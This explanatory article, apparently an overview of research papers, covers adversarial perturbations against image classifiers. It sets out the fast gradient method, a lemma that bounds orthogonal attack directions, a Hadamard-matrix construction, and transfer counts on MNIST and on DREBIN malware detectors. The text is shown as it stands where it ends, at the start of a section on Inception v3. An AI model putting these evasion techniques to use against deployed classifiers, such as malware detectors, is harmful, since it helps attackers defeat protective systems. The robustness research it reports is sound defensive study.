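# How many dimensions transferable adversarial perturbations span in image classifiers

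## Adversarial directions, transfer and what "dimension" means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Many of these perturbations transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model (the source model) also works on another (the target model), even when the two have different architectures or were trained on separate data. Transfer is a security risk because an attacker with no access to a system's internals can train a substitute model, compute perturbations on it, and try them on the real system.

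One proposed explanation of transfer is that the region of misclassified inputs around each image extends in many independent directions, which should make the regions of two models more likely to overlap. Testing this requires counting those directions, and researchers have used "dimension" to mean several different counts.

### Images as points, perturbations as arrows

A digital image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one axis per number. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, which gives a space with 784 axes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 axes. ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, also with three colour values per pixel, give 150,528 axes.

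A perturbation r is an arrow in this space from the image x to the altered image x + r. Two arrows are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so that neither has a component along the other. A space with d axes can contain at most d mutually orthogonal arrows.

The classifier scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the output label changes. The minimum fooling distance, m, is the distance from an image to the nearest point on that boundary.

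An attack also needs a budget ε, the largest perturbation it may use, and a norm in which to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length. The max norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation that shifts each of d values by ε has max norm ε but ℓ2 length ε√d, so budgets in different norms must be converted before they can be compared. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.25 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.25 × √784 = 7, while an ℓ2 length of 5, spread evenly, changes every pixel by about 0.18.

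A small perturbation can also change what an image shows. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) compared three perturbations with the same ℓ2 length, 3.96. One changed the image's true class, a random one left the class unchanged, and the last turned the image into rubbish. Goodfellow described 3.96 as small and gave 7 as the usual size. At these sizes, some apparent errors could be reasonable classifications of a changed image, which is a reason for caution about any count based on length alone.

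### The fast gradient method

The simplest attack takes one step. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label y. The loss gradient g is the direction in input space in which J rises fastest. For a small perturbation,

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g · r,

so the attacker wants the r within budget that makes the dot product g · r as large as possible. Under a max-norm budget each pixel value can move by ε regardless of the others, and the best choice moves every one of them by ε in the direction of its own gradient entry: r = ε sign(g). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. Under an ℓ2 budget the best step runs straight along the gradient, r = ε g/‖g‖₂, and the "sign" drops out of the name. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space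 of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, relied on the ℓ2 version for their direction counts.

The step is crude but works well on undefended models. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9%. Error reached 89.4% on a deeper maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error at ε = 0.1.

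"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the effect of adversarial perturbations to small changes that add up over many input dimensions. Take a linear model with d inputs whose weights have average magnitude a. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·a·d, which grows with d even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For 784 inputs and ε = 0.25, the change is 196a. For 150,528 inputs and ε = 0.007, it is about 1,054a. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero and the contributions of separate pixels mostly cancel.

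### Measuring transfer

Tramèr and colleagues measure transfer only on images that both models label correctly when clean and whose perturbed versions fool the source. The transfer rate is the share of these perturbed images that also fool the target. Without this filter, the target's error rate would also reflect images it mislabels even when clean and attacks that failed on the source. For example, suppose both models correctly label 970 of 1,000 clean images, and the attack fools the source on 900 of those. If 846 of the 900 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 94%.

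Transfer need not run equally well both ways. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second maxout network partly on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a procedure known as adversarial training. Examples made on the ordinary network produced 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one; examples made in the other direction produced 40.9%. (These are plain error rates, without the filter.)

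The rate also depends heavily on the attack, so a transfer rate quoted without its attack and budget is weak evidence about the two models. Between one pair of fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues measured 95% for the fast gradient method and 17% for an attack that searches only the zone around the image where the source model is exactly linear. The rate depends too on how far the attack pushes the image past the source model's decision boundary. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) varied a "confidence" setting that makes the attack continue until the wrong label wins by a chosen margin. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard optimisation method, an MNIST target classified 98.89% of the transferred images correctly at margin 0 and 5.24% at margin 40. On CIFAR-10, the same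 change lowered the figure only from 96.30% to 84.45%.

### From isolated pockets to broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in 2013, suggested that these examples might be extremely improbable yet scattered so densely that one lies close to almost every image, as rational numbers are among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and errs only on the rationals. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so random tests would almost surely find no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every test point. They then ask why a trained network would learn to make errors in this pattern, which the analogy does not explain.

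Transfer is hard to explain if errors occupy tiny, precisely placed pockets, because there is no evident reason for two separately trained networks to have them in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction of a perturbation matters, and that it needs a positive dot product with the gradient and enough length. To support this, they moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the fast gradient direction and plotted the score of every label. The wrong labels held over a wide, unbroken range of step sizes. This is good evidence against fine pockets on that line, but it covers only one line through one image and doesn't show how far the region spreads in other directions.

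They also proposed that models agree on the wrong label because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they generated adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored points. When the maxout network and the shallow model were both wrong, the linear classifier gave the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. They claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of cross-model errors.

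*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in piecewise-linear networks, an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces, and that the fast gradient direction crosses more pieces than random directions do. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does refute exact linearity over the length of the step, but a function can change slope many times and still rise steadily, so the result is compatible with broad, contiguous adversarial regions.

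Two-dimensional plots gave evidence that adversarial regions extend beyond a single direction. In a 2016 book chapter, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow plotted "church windows", cross-sections of the input space coloured by the model's label. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) reuses the format, with an adversarial direction on the horizontal axis and a random perpendicular direction on the vertical axis. Tramèr and colleagues cite the chapter for the finding that the space of adversarial examples is at least two-dimensional. This is a weaker claim than finding two orthogonal perturbations that each fool the model, which would require the region of errors in the plot to span at least a right angle as seen from the clean image.

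In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues conjectured that two models' adversarial regions are more likely to intersect significantly when the regions have higher dimension, and they gave this as their reason for measuring dimension. Their best-known estimate is that about 25 orthogonal directions transfer between two fully connected MNIST networks. A count on one pair of models cannot establish whether higher dimension makes intersection more likely.

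### What "dimension" can mean

By the textbook definition, every region of errors has the full dimension of the input space (784 for MNIST), however thin it is, so that definition doesn't help here. This follows because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If a wrong label has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. The published numbers measure other quantities, and not all of them measure the same one.

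An example in three-dimensional space shows the difference between them. Suppose an image is a point one metre from a flat wall, the wall is the decision boundary, and the perturbation budget is 1.5 metres.

The direction count, k, is the number of mutually orthogonal perturbations within the budget that each fool the model on one input. From the point in the sketch, two arrows at right angles can both reach the wall if each leans towards it, but three cannot, so k = 2. A larger k means that the errors cover a wider range of directions from the input. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, picture the errors around an image as a cone and take k to be the dimension of one slice through it. The literature usually calls the space that the successful arrows span an adversarial subspace. "Cone" is more exact, because a subspace that contains an arrow towards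 the wall also contains its reverse, which leads away from the wall. Often only a cone inside the subspace fools the model. The shared adversarial subspace is the part whose perturbations fool two or more models.

A different experiment chooses a subspace without looking at the model, then lets the attacker search inside it. "Dimension" here means the size of the subspace in which the attack succeeds. If the attacker in the sketch is confined to a random line through the point, the wall is within reach one time in three. On a random plane the chance is about 75%, and with all of space available it is certain. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey et al., 2023) motivates this set-up with an adversary who can alter only 50 of a model's 500 inputs. A small dimension in this experiment means the model is vulnerable even to a badly restricted attacker, whereas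 in the direction count a large number is the sign of vulnerability.

The last quantity is defined for a dataset, as the number of basis directions needed to describe the perturbations collected from many images. Suppose the sketch contains a hundred points, each one metre from its own wall, and we record the shortest arrow from each point to its wall. If all the walls are parallel, one basis direction describes all hundred arrows, but if the walls face in many different directions, it takes three. The direction count at each point is 2 in both cases. A dataset's perturbations can therefore have a low-dimensional description even if the count at each image is high, and images that each have many adversarial directions need not share them.

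In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions among earlier studies. Their own subspaces consist of orthogonal directions from a given image towards the nearest boundary. They contrast these with the random subspaces of some earlier work and with subspaces of universal perturbations, which work across many images. They describe universal perturbations as "transferring" across inputs, which is different from transfer between models.

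Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic of another sort, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied it to adversarial examples, mostly through the activations in a network's hidden layers. For a point x with its q nearest neighbours at distances r₁ to r_q, the estimate is

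LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/q) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_q) ],

with the sum running over all q neighbours. In a cloud of points that fills D dimensions evenly, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 2 to the power D. When D is high, most neighbours therefore sit nearly as far away as the last one, the logarithms are close to zero, and the estimate is large. It describes how data crowd around a point and involves no count of orthogonal perturbations that fool a model.

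It has also proved unreliable for describing adversarial examples. Lu and colleagues found that a detector based on it caught 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at margin 0 but only 43% at margin 20, even when trained on the same attack at the same setting. On examples transferred from another network, such detectors caught at most 48% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10.

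## The mathematical limit on directions that follow one gradient

There is a general limit on how many orthogonal directions a single gradient can account for, and the count of 2 in the flat-wall sketch is one case of it. Tramèr and colleagues proved this limit as a lemma and used it to develop a counting method called the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS).

### The lemma and its proof

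Let ĝ be the loss gradient scaled to length 1. Let r₁, …, r_k be mutually orthogonal arrows, also of length 1, in a space with d axes. The component of rᵢ along the gradient is the dot product ĝ · rᵢ, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose every one of these components has to be at least α, a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible k is then

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

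The upper bound comes from Pythagoras. Orthogonal arrows of length 1 can serve as axes of a coordinate system, and the squared components of ĝ along a full set of axes add up to 1. The k arrows may be only part of a full set, so

(ĝ · r₁)² + … + (ĝ · r_k)² ≤ 1.

Each term on the left is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1 and k ≤ 1/α². Arrows shorter than 1 would not raise this limit, because shortening an arrow also shortens its component along the gradient.

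A construction shows that k can actually get this high. Let k be ⌊1/α²⌋, assuming that this is no more than d, and take the first k coordinate axes, e₁ to e_k. The arrow

z = (e₁ + … + e_k)/√k

runs along the diagonal of the cube that has these axes as edges. It has length 1, and its component along each of the k axes is 1/√k. Now rotate the whole space so that z lands on ĝ. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the k axes land on k orthogonal arrows of length 1, each with a component of 1/√k along the gradient. Since k is at most 1/α², 1/√k is at least α, as required.

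So the k directions are the edges that meet at one corner of a k-dimensional cube, and the gradient lies along the diagonal from that corner. Each direction makes an angle of 45° with the gradient when there are two directions, 78.5° when there are 25, and 84.3° when there are 100. In a large set, every direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

When the space has more than two axes and k is at least 2, the cube can also be rotated about its diagonal without changing any of this, so infinitely many sets of k directions are equally good under the lemma. On a real network, which is only roughly linear, two such sets could yield different numbers of successful perturbations.

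### From alignment to budget

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε scales each arrow to length ε. Under the linear approximation, the perturbation εrᵢ raises the loss by ε‖g‖(ĝ · rᵢ), where ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 length of the gradient. If the model gives a wrong label once the loss has risen by γ, each arrow needs a component of at least γ/(ε‖g‖). The lemma then gives

α = γ/(ε‖g‖) and k = ⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋,

with d as the ceiling.

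For a linear model with two classes this simplifies further. Measure the model's error by the wrong label's score minus the right label's score, which rises at the constant rate ‖g‖ along the gradient. The distance to the decision boundary is then γ/‖g‖, which is the minimum fooling distance m, and so

k = ⌊(ε/m)²⌋.

With ε = 5 and m = 1 the count is 25. Doubling the budget to 10 raises it to 100, and so does keeping the budget at 5 and halving m. (At exactly these values the perturbed images land on the boundary, so the attacker needs a hair more budget to cross it.)

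| Budget as a multiple of m | Direction count k | Angle between each direction and the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 1.5 | 2 | 45° |
| 2 | 4 | 60° |
| 5 | 25 | 78.5° |
| 10 | 100 | 84.3° |
| 28 | 784 | 88.0° |

The last row is the upper limit for MNIST, where d = 784 = 28². The corresponding multiples are about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues specified only a large enough ε. The formula gives its size in the linear case, where k orthogonal directions need a budget of m√k.

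The two 2017 versions of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues define α differently. One correctly gives α = γ/(ε‖g‖), while the May 2017 revision inverts the ratio to α = ε‖g‖/γ. In the example with ε = 5 and m = 1, the correct ratio gives α = 1/5 and 25 directions. The inverted ratio gives α = 5, which is impossible because α is a cosine. Substituting 5 into the lemma anyway gives 1/25, which rounds down to zero directions, even though the attack has five times the required perturbation budget.

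In the linear case, the maximum number of directions grows with the square of ε and shrinks with the square of γ. The paper's informal summary also reverses these effects, describing the number as growing in proportion to γ and shrinking in proportion to ε. It correctly links a smoother loss to fewer directions if "smooth" means a small gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives the correct relation, showing that there are k orthogonal perturbations of length ε that each satisfy g · rᵢ ≥ ε‖g‖/√k, and that no larger value is possible on the right. Setting ε‖g‖/√k equal to γ and solving for k gives the formula above.

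The slip probably did not distort the measured counts. Tramèr and colleagues did not know the right γ for each image, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most perturbations the network actually misclassified. The slip could have led them to try poor values, but not to count a failed perturbation as successful.

Because the count depends on a square, a few images very close to the boundary can dominate a reported mean. Suppose ε = 5, and half the images in a test set have a fooling distance of m = 0.5 and half have m = 2. Their counts are 100 and 6, which average 53, but an image at the average fooling distance of 1.25 has a count of 16.

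Pixel values must also stay within a permitted range. Clipping a perturbed image to that range changes the perturbation's direction. For 100 MNIST images, Paiton and colleagues found that no pair of GAAS vectors remained exactly orthogonal after clipping.

### A linear model already has many directions

The formula gives a two-class linear model a direction count of 100 at ε = 10m, even though the model's decision boundary is flat and its errors within the budget fill a single cap cut from a ball by a plane. A high count may therefore mean only that the budget is several times m. On its own, it is not evidence of a complicated error region or of anything peculiar to deep networks.

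Results from a linear MNIST classifier give a lower bound on the number of orthogonal directions for real data. Tramèr and colleagues trained the classifier to tell 3s from 7s with 98.2% accuracy. They then moved each digit 4 units towards the other class, along the line joining the two class averages. The cosine between that line and the classifier's weight vector was 0.55, so each digit moved 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 units closer to the boundary. Accuracy fell to 39%. Leaving clipping aside, about 59% of the digits must therefore have been within 2.2 units of the boundary (m ≤ 2.2). For those digits, the formula gives at least (4/2.2)² ≈ 3.3, which means three or more orthogonal directions at ε = 4. This bound is conservative because the experiment did not measure how far below 2.2 m was.

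The formula covers only directions that lean towards one gradient, and an image may have several boundaries near it, so some models can have more directions than the formula allows. Suppose the image is a point at the centre of a cubical room, with each wall one metre away, and the budget is one metre. With a single wall, k would be 1, but in the room it is 3, because the point can move straight towards any of three walls that meet at a corner. In a d-dimensional room, k = d. Even a linear classifier with ten classes can have some of this structure, since each of the nine wrong labels can have its own boundary.

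This makes (ε/m)² more useful as a baseline than as a prediction. If a network's true count at some image is well above (ε/m)², a single flat boundary cannot explain it, so there must be several boundaries or one that curves inward. If the count is well below, the boundary probably curves away from the image. Readers can make this comparison only if a paper reports both k and m.

### Why the fooling directions form a cone

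Only a cone of perturbations within the subspace spanned by the k directions fools a linear model, because reversing a successful perturbation makes it fail. At full budget, the cone contains the directions within arccos(m/ε) of the gradient, which is 78.5° at ε = 5m. This angle approaches 90° as the budget grows but never reaches it, so the cone always fills less than half of the subspace.

How much of the subspace works can be calculated. Write a perturbation of length ε as

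r = ε(c₁r₁ + … + c_k r_k), with c₁² + … + c_k² = 1.

Its component along the gradient is ε(c₁ + … + c_k)/√k. Take the case where the budget is just enough for k directions, so that ε = m√k. The perturbation then moves the image a distance m(c₁ + … + c_k) towards the boundary, and it reaches the boundary when

c₁ + … + c_k ≥ 1.

A single direction has one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its weights sum to 1, which is just enough to succeed. Drawing each weight from a normal distribution and rescaling the result makes every direction in the subspace equally likely. The sum of the weights then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. For large k it is close to normally distributed and exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, compared with 25% for k = 2 and 16.4% for k = 25. The chance is higher if the subspace contains fewer directions than the budget would allow, but it stays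 below one half because reversing any successful direction gives one that fails.

If no weight is negative and the squares of the weights add up to 1, the weights add up to at least 1. Every such mix therefore reaches the boundary, and any mix of two or more directions goes past it. Two directions in equal parts carry the image 1.41m towards the boundary. With k = 25, equal parts of all 25 directions reproduce the gradient and carry the image 5m, while random positive weights (the absolute values of normal draws) carry it about 4m. A reported success rate for "random" perturbations from an adversarial subspace is hard to interpret without knowing whether the weights could be negative, because in a linear model excluding negative weights can raise the rate from 16% to 100%.

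Tramèr and colleagues also looked for orthogonal perturbations inside the region around an image where a network is exactly linear, and wrongly stated that every full-length perturbation in the subspace they span is adversarial. The subspace also contains the reverse of each successful perturbation, which lowers the loss instead of raising it. Linearity does guarantee that weighted averages of the successful perturbations succeed, but these averages are usually shorter than the budget allows. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives another objection to the word "subspace", which is that a subspace must contain the zero perturbation, and that perturbation is not adversarial.

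The cone is also tiny compared with the input space, even when k is in the tens, so random testing would almost never find an error. On MNIST, a random direction typically has a component of 1/28, or 0.036, along the gradient, but at ε = 5m it needs at least 0.2 to cause an error. Random noise at full budget would reach that roughly once in 100 million attempts, even though the image has 25 orthogonal directions that work.

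### The construction for the maximum norm

GAAS works with the ℓ2 norm. It doesn't carry over directly to the max norm, because rotating a vector preserves its ℓ2 length but not the size of its largest entry. A rotated axis might put most of its length into a few pixels and exceed the max-norm limit there. Tramèr and colleagues left the max-norm version as an open problem, and an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives a construction.

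Let s be the gradient's sign pattern, a list of d entries that are each +1 or −1. The fast gradient sign method uses the perturbation εs, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ under the linear approximation, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. We want k orthogonal sign patterns that each agree with s as much as possible. The dot product of two sign patterns is the number of places where they agree minus the number where they differ, so its maximum is d. By the same sum-of-squares argument, if all k patterns have a dot product of at least αd with s, then α is at most 1/√k.

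A simple way to construct k orthogonal perturbations is to divide the image into k equal blocks and let each perturbation equal s in one block and zero elsewhere. They are orthogonal because no two change the same pixels. But each has a dot product with s of only d/k, which falls short of the limit by a factor of √k, because it leaves most of the pixels unchanged.

The better construction uses all of them. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, and it is regular if all its rows have the same sum. For a regular table with k rows that sum can be taken as √k. The smallest useful case has four rows:

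(+1, +1, +1, −1)
(+1, +1, −1, +1)
(+1, −1, +1, +1)
(−1, +1, +1, +1)

Any two rows agree in two places and differ in two, so their dot product is zero, and every row adds up to 2 = √4. Perturbation i is row i repeated to cover all d pixel values, multiplied entry by entry by s, and scaled by ε. Multiplying by s flips signs in the same places for every perturbation, so the perturbations remain orthogonal. Each one is built from d/k copies of a row that sums to √k, so its dot product with s before scaling by ε is d/√k, which is exactly the limit.

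In this construction, each perturbation follows the gradient's sign in more than half of the pixels (75% for k = 4, 62.5% for k = 16 and 55% for k = 100) and opposes it in the rest. Regular Hadamard matrices exist only for orders of the form 4u², where u is a whole number, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* uses known ones of order 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. If k does not divide d, the leftover entries are set to zero. On MNIST, orders 4 and 16 fit exactly, while 36, 64 and 100 need the added zeros.

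Agreement with s is not quite what an attacker wants, though. The loss depends on g, whose entries differ in size, and a perturbation might happen to oppose the gradient in the very pixels that matter most. The remedy in the appendix is to shuffle the pixels at random before assigning the rows. The expected dot product of each sign pattern with g is then ‖g‖₁/√k. This is a statement about averages, so some of the k perturbations can fall short while others overshoot. (The columns of a regular Hadamard matrix also add up to √k, so when k divides d the average over the k perturbations is exactly ‖g‖₁/√k for every shuffle. Only the spread around it changes.)

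For a linear model, the matching formula is still (ε/m)², with both quantities in the max norm. A budget ten times m gives 100 directions that reach the boundary on average, where the block method would give 10. But (ε/m)² is no longer an upper limit, because the proof limits agreement with the sign pattern, not with the gradient. In an extreme case, an image has four pixels, only the first affects the model, and ε = m. The formula gives one direction, but the patterns (+1, +1, +1, +1), (+1, +1, −1, −1), (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1) are orthogonal and all raise the first pixel by the full budget, so all four reach the boundary. Under the max norm, changing pixels that don't affect the model leaves the full budget available for those that do, so the attacker can use the former to make the perturbations orthogonal.

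## Counts from gradient-aligned directions

The figure of about 25 dimensions comes from a single experiment on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues used GAAS to find orthogonal perturbations that fooled one network, then tried each on a second network. An average of 24.87 perturbations per image fooled both. With a pair of convolutional networks, the average was 2.24.

### Two fully connected networks

The target was a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it, with 300 units per layer. The source was a shallower, two-layer version of the same design. Perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most 5, between the lengths Goodfellow described as small (3.96) and usual (7).

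For each image, Tramèr and colleagues chose the value of γ, the assumed rise in loss, that produced the most perturbations able to fool the source model. A lower γ gives more directions, but each is less aligned with the gradient, so more of them are likely to fail. If we ignore the orthogonality lost to clipping, the count is a lower bound, because other values of γ or another rotation of the set might have given more.

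Images had an average of 44.28 adversarial directions on the source model, and the most vulnerable images had over 200. On average, 24.87 of the 44.28 directions (56%) also fooled the target model. A single step directly along the gradient transferred more often, at 94%.

The likely reason is that each GAAS direction is only weakly aligned with the gradient. In a set of 44 directions, each has a component along the gradient equal to 1/√44, or about 0.15, of its length. A perturbation of length 5 along one of them therefore moves the image about 0.75 along the gradient and 4.94 at right angles to it, whereas a gradient step of the same length moves it the full 5 along the gradient. If the two networks share mainly the gradient direction, only a small part of a GAAS perturbation lies along the direction they share.

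GAAS takes only the gradient and the number of directions from the model, and an arbitrary rotation determines the rest, so the part of each direction at right angles to the gradient contains little information about the network. The 44 directions therefore show that an attacker can turn about 81° away from the gradient in many different ways and still cause an error. They are not 44 separate weaknesses that the network has learned. The 25 shared directions likewise describe how broad the error region is around one direction.

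The count of 44 is higher than the formula (ε/m)² gives for a single flat boundary, although the comparison is rough. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the decision boundary along the gradient for an undefended network of the deeper design, which gives about 9 directions. The counts may differ because the 1.64 comes from a different network. Images very close to the boundary may also have raised the mean count, since the formula gives 200 directions at a distance of 0.35, or several boundaries may lie near each digit. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the distance and the count for each image on the same network.

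### Two convolutional networks

The second MNIST experiment used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The source had three convolutional layers, and the target had two followed by a fully connected layer. The gradient step transferred less often between them, at 68% or 69% (the paper gives both figures). GAAS found 15.18 directions on the source, and 2.24 of them (15%) transferred.

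The fully connected pair has more directions and more transfer than the convolutional pair. The convolutional networks also differ more from each other in design, which could reduce transfer by itself. Two pairs of networks are too few to separate the effect of design from any effect of the number of directions.

For each pair, Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the successful directions span. With the fully connected networks, 99% of these fooled the source and 89% fooled the target. With the convolutional networks, 80% fooled the source and 63% fooled the target.

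### Why mixtures transfer better than single directions

In the convolutional results, only about 2 directions in 15 fool the target, yet 63% of random mixtures of directions do. This can happen because the GAAS directions lie near the edge of the source's cone of successful perturbations, while a mixture with positive weights lies much closer to the centre.

In a set of 15, each direction is 75° away from the gradient, so a perturbation of length 5 along one of them moves the image about 1.3 units in the gradient direction. A random mixture of the directions with positive weights is typically about 36° away from the gradient, so a perturbation of the same length moves the image about 4 units. Suppose the target has the same gradient direction as the source, but its boundary is 2 units from the image. Almost every positive mixture then reaches that boundary, although none of the 15 directions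 does so alone.

This example also shows why the number of directions that transfer can understate how many adversarial directions two models share. A linear target with its boundary 2 units away would have (5/2)² adversarial directions, rounded down to 6. All 6 perturbations would also fool the source, because its boundary is nearer. The networks would therefore share at least 6 orthogonal directions, but none of the source's 15 directions would transfer to the target. Tramèr and colleagues chose each set to maximise the number of successes on the source, so 24.87 and 2.24 are lower limits on the number of shared directions. A smaller set more closely aligned with the gradient might have transferred better.

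The 63% is an average over images, and the rate may also vary widely between them. Positive mixtures resemble the gradient step, so they may succeed nearly always on images where that step transfers and rarely on the others. The similar overall rates are consistent with this, at 63% for the mixtures and 69% for the gradient step, or 89% and 94% for the fully connected pair. However, the average would be the same if the mixtures succeeded 63% of the time on every image.

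All of this assumes positive weights, but Tramèr and colleagues do not state how they drew the samples. If they allowed negative weights, a linear source would misclassify fewer than half of the samples, far below the observed rates of 99% and 80%. So either they used positive weights, or the networks also make errors in the opposite directions.

Positive weights seem more likely because, with negative weights allowed, a typical sample from a 44-dimensional span would move only about 0.75 units along the gradient, forwards or backwards, and the rest of its movement would be in arbitrary directions. Such a sample would be hard to distinguish from random noise, which rarely causes errors at such lengths.

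The 99% for the fully connected source is close to the 100% that positive weights would give if the boundary were flat. The 80% for the convolutional source suggests that its boundary curves away between the directions, or that some images had no successful directions. Either way, the samples are good evidence that errors fill most of the region between the successful directions, which would not happen if the errors were in isolated pockets.

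### Other ways of searching

Tramèr and colleagues tried two other search methods on fully connected MNIST networks, and both found far fewer directions. The table lists the transfer rate for each method when used as an ordinary attack, with one perturbation per image.

| Search method | Networks | Transfer rate | Directions found on source | Directions that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order approximation | Fully connected | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
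| Convex optimisation in a linear region | Fully connected | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| GAAS | Fully connected | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| GAAS | Convolutional | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The second-order method takes the curvature of the loss into account as well as its slope. It looks for the perturbation r within budget that maximises

g · r + ½ rᵀHr,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes from place to place. After finding one solution, the method removes that direction from both g and H and solves the problem again, so the next solution is orthogonal to the first.

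Rectified linear units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so networks built from them have curvature only where linear pieces meet. Tramèr and colleagues therefore switched the source to smooth hyperbolic tangent units. Even then, the entries of H were small, and the best perturbation ran almost exactly along the gradient. The best perturbation orthogonal to the gradient did not fool the network.

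This method would find only one direction in a two-class linear model, however large the budget. Its first perturbation lies along the gradient, so every direction orthogonal to it runs parallel to the decision boundary. GAAS gets a higher count because it chooses directions that each have an equal component along the gradient. The result of 1.00 is therefore compatible with a broad error region, and it differs from 44.28 mostly because the two methods choose their directions differently.

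The convex method builds on a 2016 attack by Bastani and colleagues. A network of rectified linear units divides the input space into regions, and within each region its scores are exactly linear. The attack searches only the image's region for a perturbation within budget that gives the second-highest-scoring label a higher score than the original label. Because all the constraints are convex, a standard solver can find such a perturbation or establish that none exists. Tramèr and colleagues required each new perturbation to be orthogonal to the earlier ones and repeated the search until no solution remained.

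The attack found at least one successful perturbation on the source model for 93% of test images. It found an average of 2.58 orthogonal directions per image, and 47 for the most vulnerable image. The perturbations transferred poorly, and for 70% of images, none of the successful ones fooled the target model.

The main limitation is that the search covers only the small region where the network is exactly linear. On the deeper fully connected network, with a budget of 5, it found no solution for any image tested, although the fast gradient sign method always succeeded, so the nearest errors evidently lay outside that region. A perturbation confined to a small region may also cross the source network's decision boundary only narrowly, which would help explain why so few transferred.

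### A check on malware

The only count outside image classification used DREBIN, a collection of malicious and harmless Android apps. Each feature is binary and records whether an app has a certain property. Tramèr and colleagues took a balanced subset of the apps and reduced the number of features from about 500,000 to 1,000. Their models classified more than 94% of the apps correctly.

GAAS rotates perturbations into arbitrary directions, which makes no sense for features that are only on or off. For these features, the researchers instead adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which ranks features by how much changing them would push the model towards an error. They divided the highest-ranked features into groups of at most ten, with roughly equal total scores, and changed one group at a time. The groups shared no features, so the perturbations were orthogonal. They tried several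 numbers of groups for each app.

For 89% of apps, at least one group fooled the source model. On average, 42 groups fooled the source model, and 22 of these also fooled the target. This 52% share is close to the 56% for the fully connected MNIST pair, although the data, the attack and the measure of size all differ. In a control test, apps with ten features changed at random produced no more errors than unaltered apps.

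The DREBIN count is in one respect better evidence of separate weaknesses than the GAAS count, because each DREBIN group contains a different piece of the gradient, while every GAAS direction contains a weakened copy of the whole gradient. If all 42 successful groups had the full 10 features, they would involve 420 of the 1,000 features.

But the researchers chose those features for their large influence on classification, which makes vulnerable groups easier to find. For the same reason, they did not expect a larger feature set to raise the count much. They also did not check whether every altered program still did what the original did, so some of the 42 changes might be useless to a real attacker.

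### Inception v3 on ImageNet

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extends the counts to ImageNet, using the max-norm version of GAAS. It compares three versions of Inception v3, a large convolutional network from Google. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training with a single-step attack computed on the network itself. For the third, the training examples also included perturbations computed on two other networks, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. This procedure, ensemble adversarial training, is meant to add attacks whose strength does not depend on the network being trained.

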